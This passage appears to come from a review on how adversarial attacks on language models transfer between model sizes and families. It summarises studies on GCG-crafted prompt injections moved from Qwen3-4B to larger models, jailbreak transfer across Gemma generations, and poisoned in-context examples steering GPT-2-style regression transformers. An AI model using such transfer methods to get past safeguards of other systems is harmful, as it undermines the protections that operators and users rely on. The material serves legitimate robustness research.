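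Comparisons within one model family are more useful for judging the effect of size. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG to prepare prompt injections on Qwen3-4B and replayed the successful ones on seven other models. On other Qwen models, roughly a quarter to a third of the attempts succeeded. Even on the version with 235 billion parameters, almost 60 times the size of Qwen3-4B, two versions of the attack succeeded 24.4% and 29.6% of the time. A variant of that model trained to reason at length was slightly more resistant, with rates of 21.7% and 22.3%.

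Text from the small surrogate was fairly effective against a huge model from its own family but mostly failed on other families, where the best result was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This fits the idea that transfer depends more on similarity than on size. The test covered only 20 pairs of tasks, so the modest decline with size could be due to chance.

Attacks don't always transfer well within a model family, however. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) developed attacks on each of four generations of Gemma and replayed them on the other three. The replayed attacks produced harmful answers 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, compared with 12.3% to 33.7% on the generation they were developed on. Gemma 4 was the most resistant to attacks from other generations, at 1.4% to 2.8%. But attacks developed on Gemma 4 also transferred poorly to the older models, so any advantage from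 using a stronger source model was much smaller than in the competition.

The transfer rate in the Gemma study also depends heavily on how success is defined. Replayed attacks avoided a refusal 44% to 52% of the time on Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, and 14% to 18% of the time on Gemma 4. An earlier version of the paper reported these much higher figures as the transfer success rate. But a model can fail to refuse and still say nothing harmful, for example because it misunderstood the request.

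One result does look like an effect of model size. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks found on a 70-billion-parameter model worked on an 8-billion-parameter model 92% of the time, counting an attack as successful if any of four tries worked, but they transferred much less well to a 120-billion-parameter model.

### Transformers trained for linear regression

Chat models of different sizes usually differ in their training as well. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training small transformers from scratch on an artificial task. These models have the same design as GPT-2 but work with numbers instead of text and have no safety training.

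Each prompt contains 40 examples. An example is a list of 20 numbers, x, and an answer, y, calculated as

y = w · x

where w is a hidden list of 20 weights that changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to work out the pattern from the examples and predict y for a new x. The attacker changes a few examples to make the model predict a particular wrong number. Anwar and colleagues used white-box access to find these changes on one model, then gave the altered prompt to another model without adjusting it. They measured how far the second model's prediction was from the number that the attacker wanted:

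error = the average of (prediction − attacker's number)²

A low error means that the attack transferred.

The first comparison was between models that differed only in their random seed. Attacks that changed three examples transferred well between models with three or six layers. Transfer declined as the number of layers increased, even though the models did about equally well on ordinary prompts. The pattern was similar between models of different sizes. Attacks transferred among small and medium models but not to larger ones, and attacks prepared on larger models transferred poorly to every other size.

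In this task, models with more layers were harder to fool with attacks prepared on another model, but white-box attacks, which use the target model's own parameters, did not become consistently less effective. Testing only white-box attacks would have missed the benefit of size against query-free attacks.

Anwar and colleagues suggest that larger transformers may learn different methods for the same task. A simpler case shows why that would prevent attacks from transferring. Suppose x is a single number, y = wx, and the examples are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), so w is 2. One method estimates w by least squares, and another takes the median of y/x. Both give 2, and they agree whenever the examples are consistent with a single w. If an attacker changes the last example to (3, 12), least squares gives about 3.3 but the median is still 2, so the attack on the first method doesn't transfer to the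 second.

These experiments count an attack as successful only if it makes the model predict one particular number. In another test, Anwar and colleagues used attacks derived from a simplified, single-layer transformer. These attacks failed to make the GPT-2-style models predict the chosen number but still pushed their predictions far from the correct one. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer might therefore have more success against large models than the main results suggest.

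In the competition, attacks on the strongest chat model worked on all the others, whereas attacks on the largest regression models worked on hardly any other models. The competition's participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, which every chat model has learned to follow. The regression attacks were numbers fitted to one network, and a larger network may have more peculiarities to fit.
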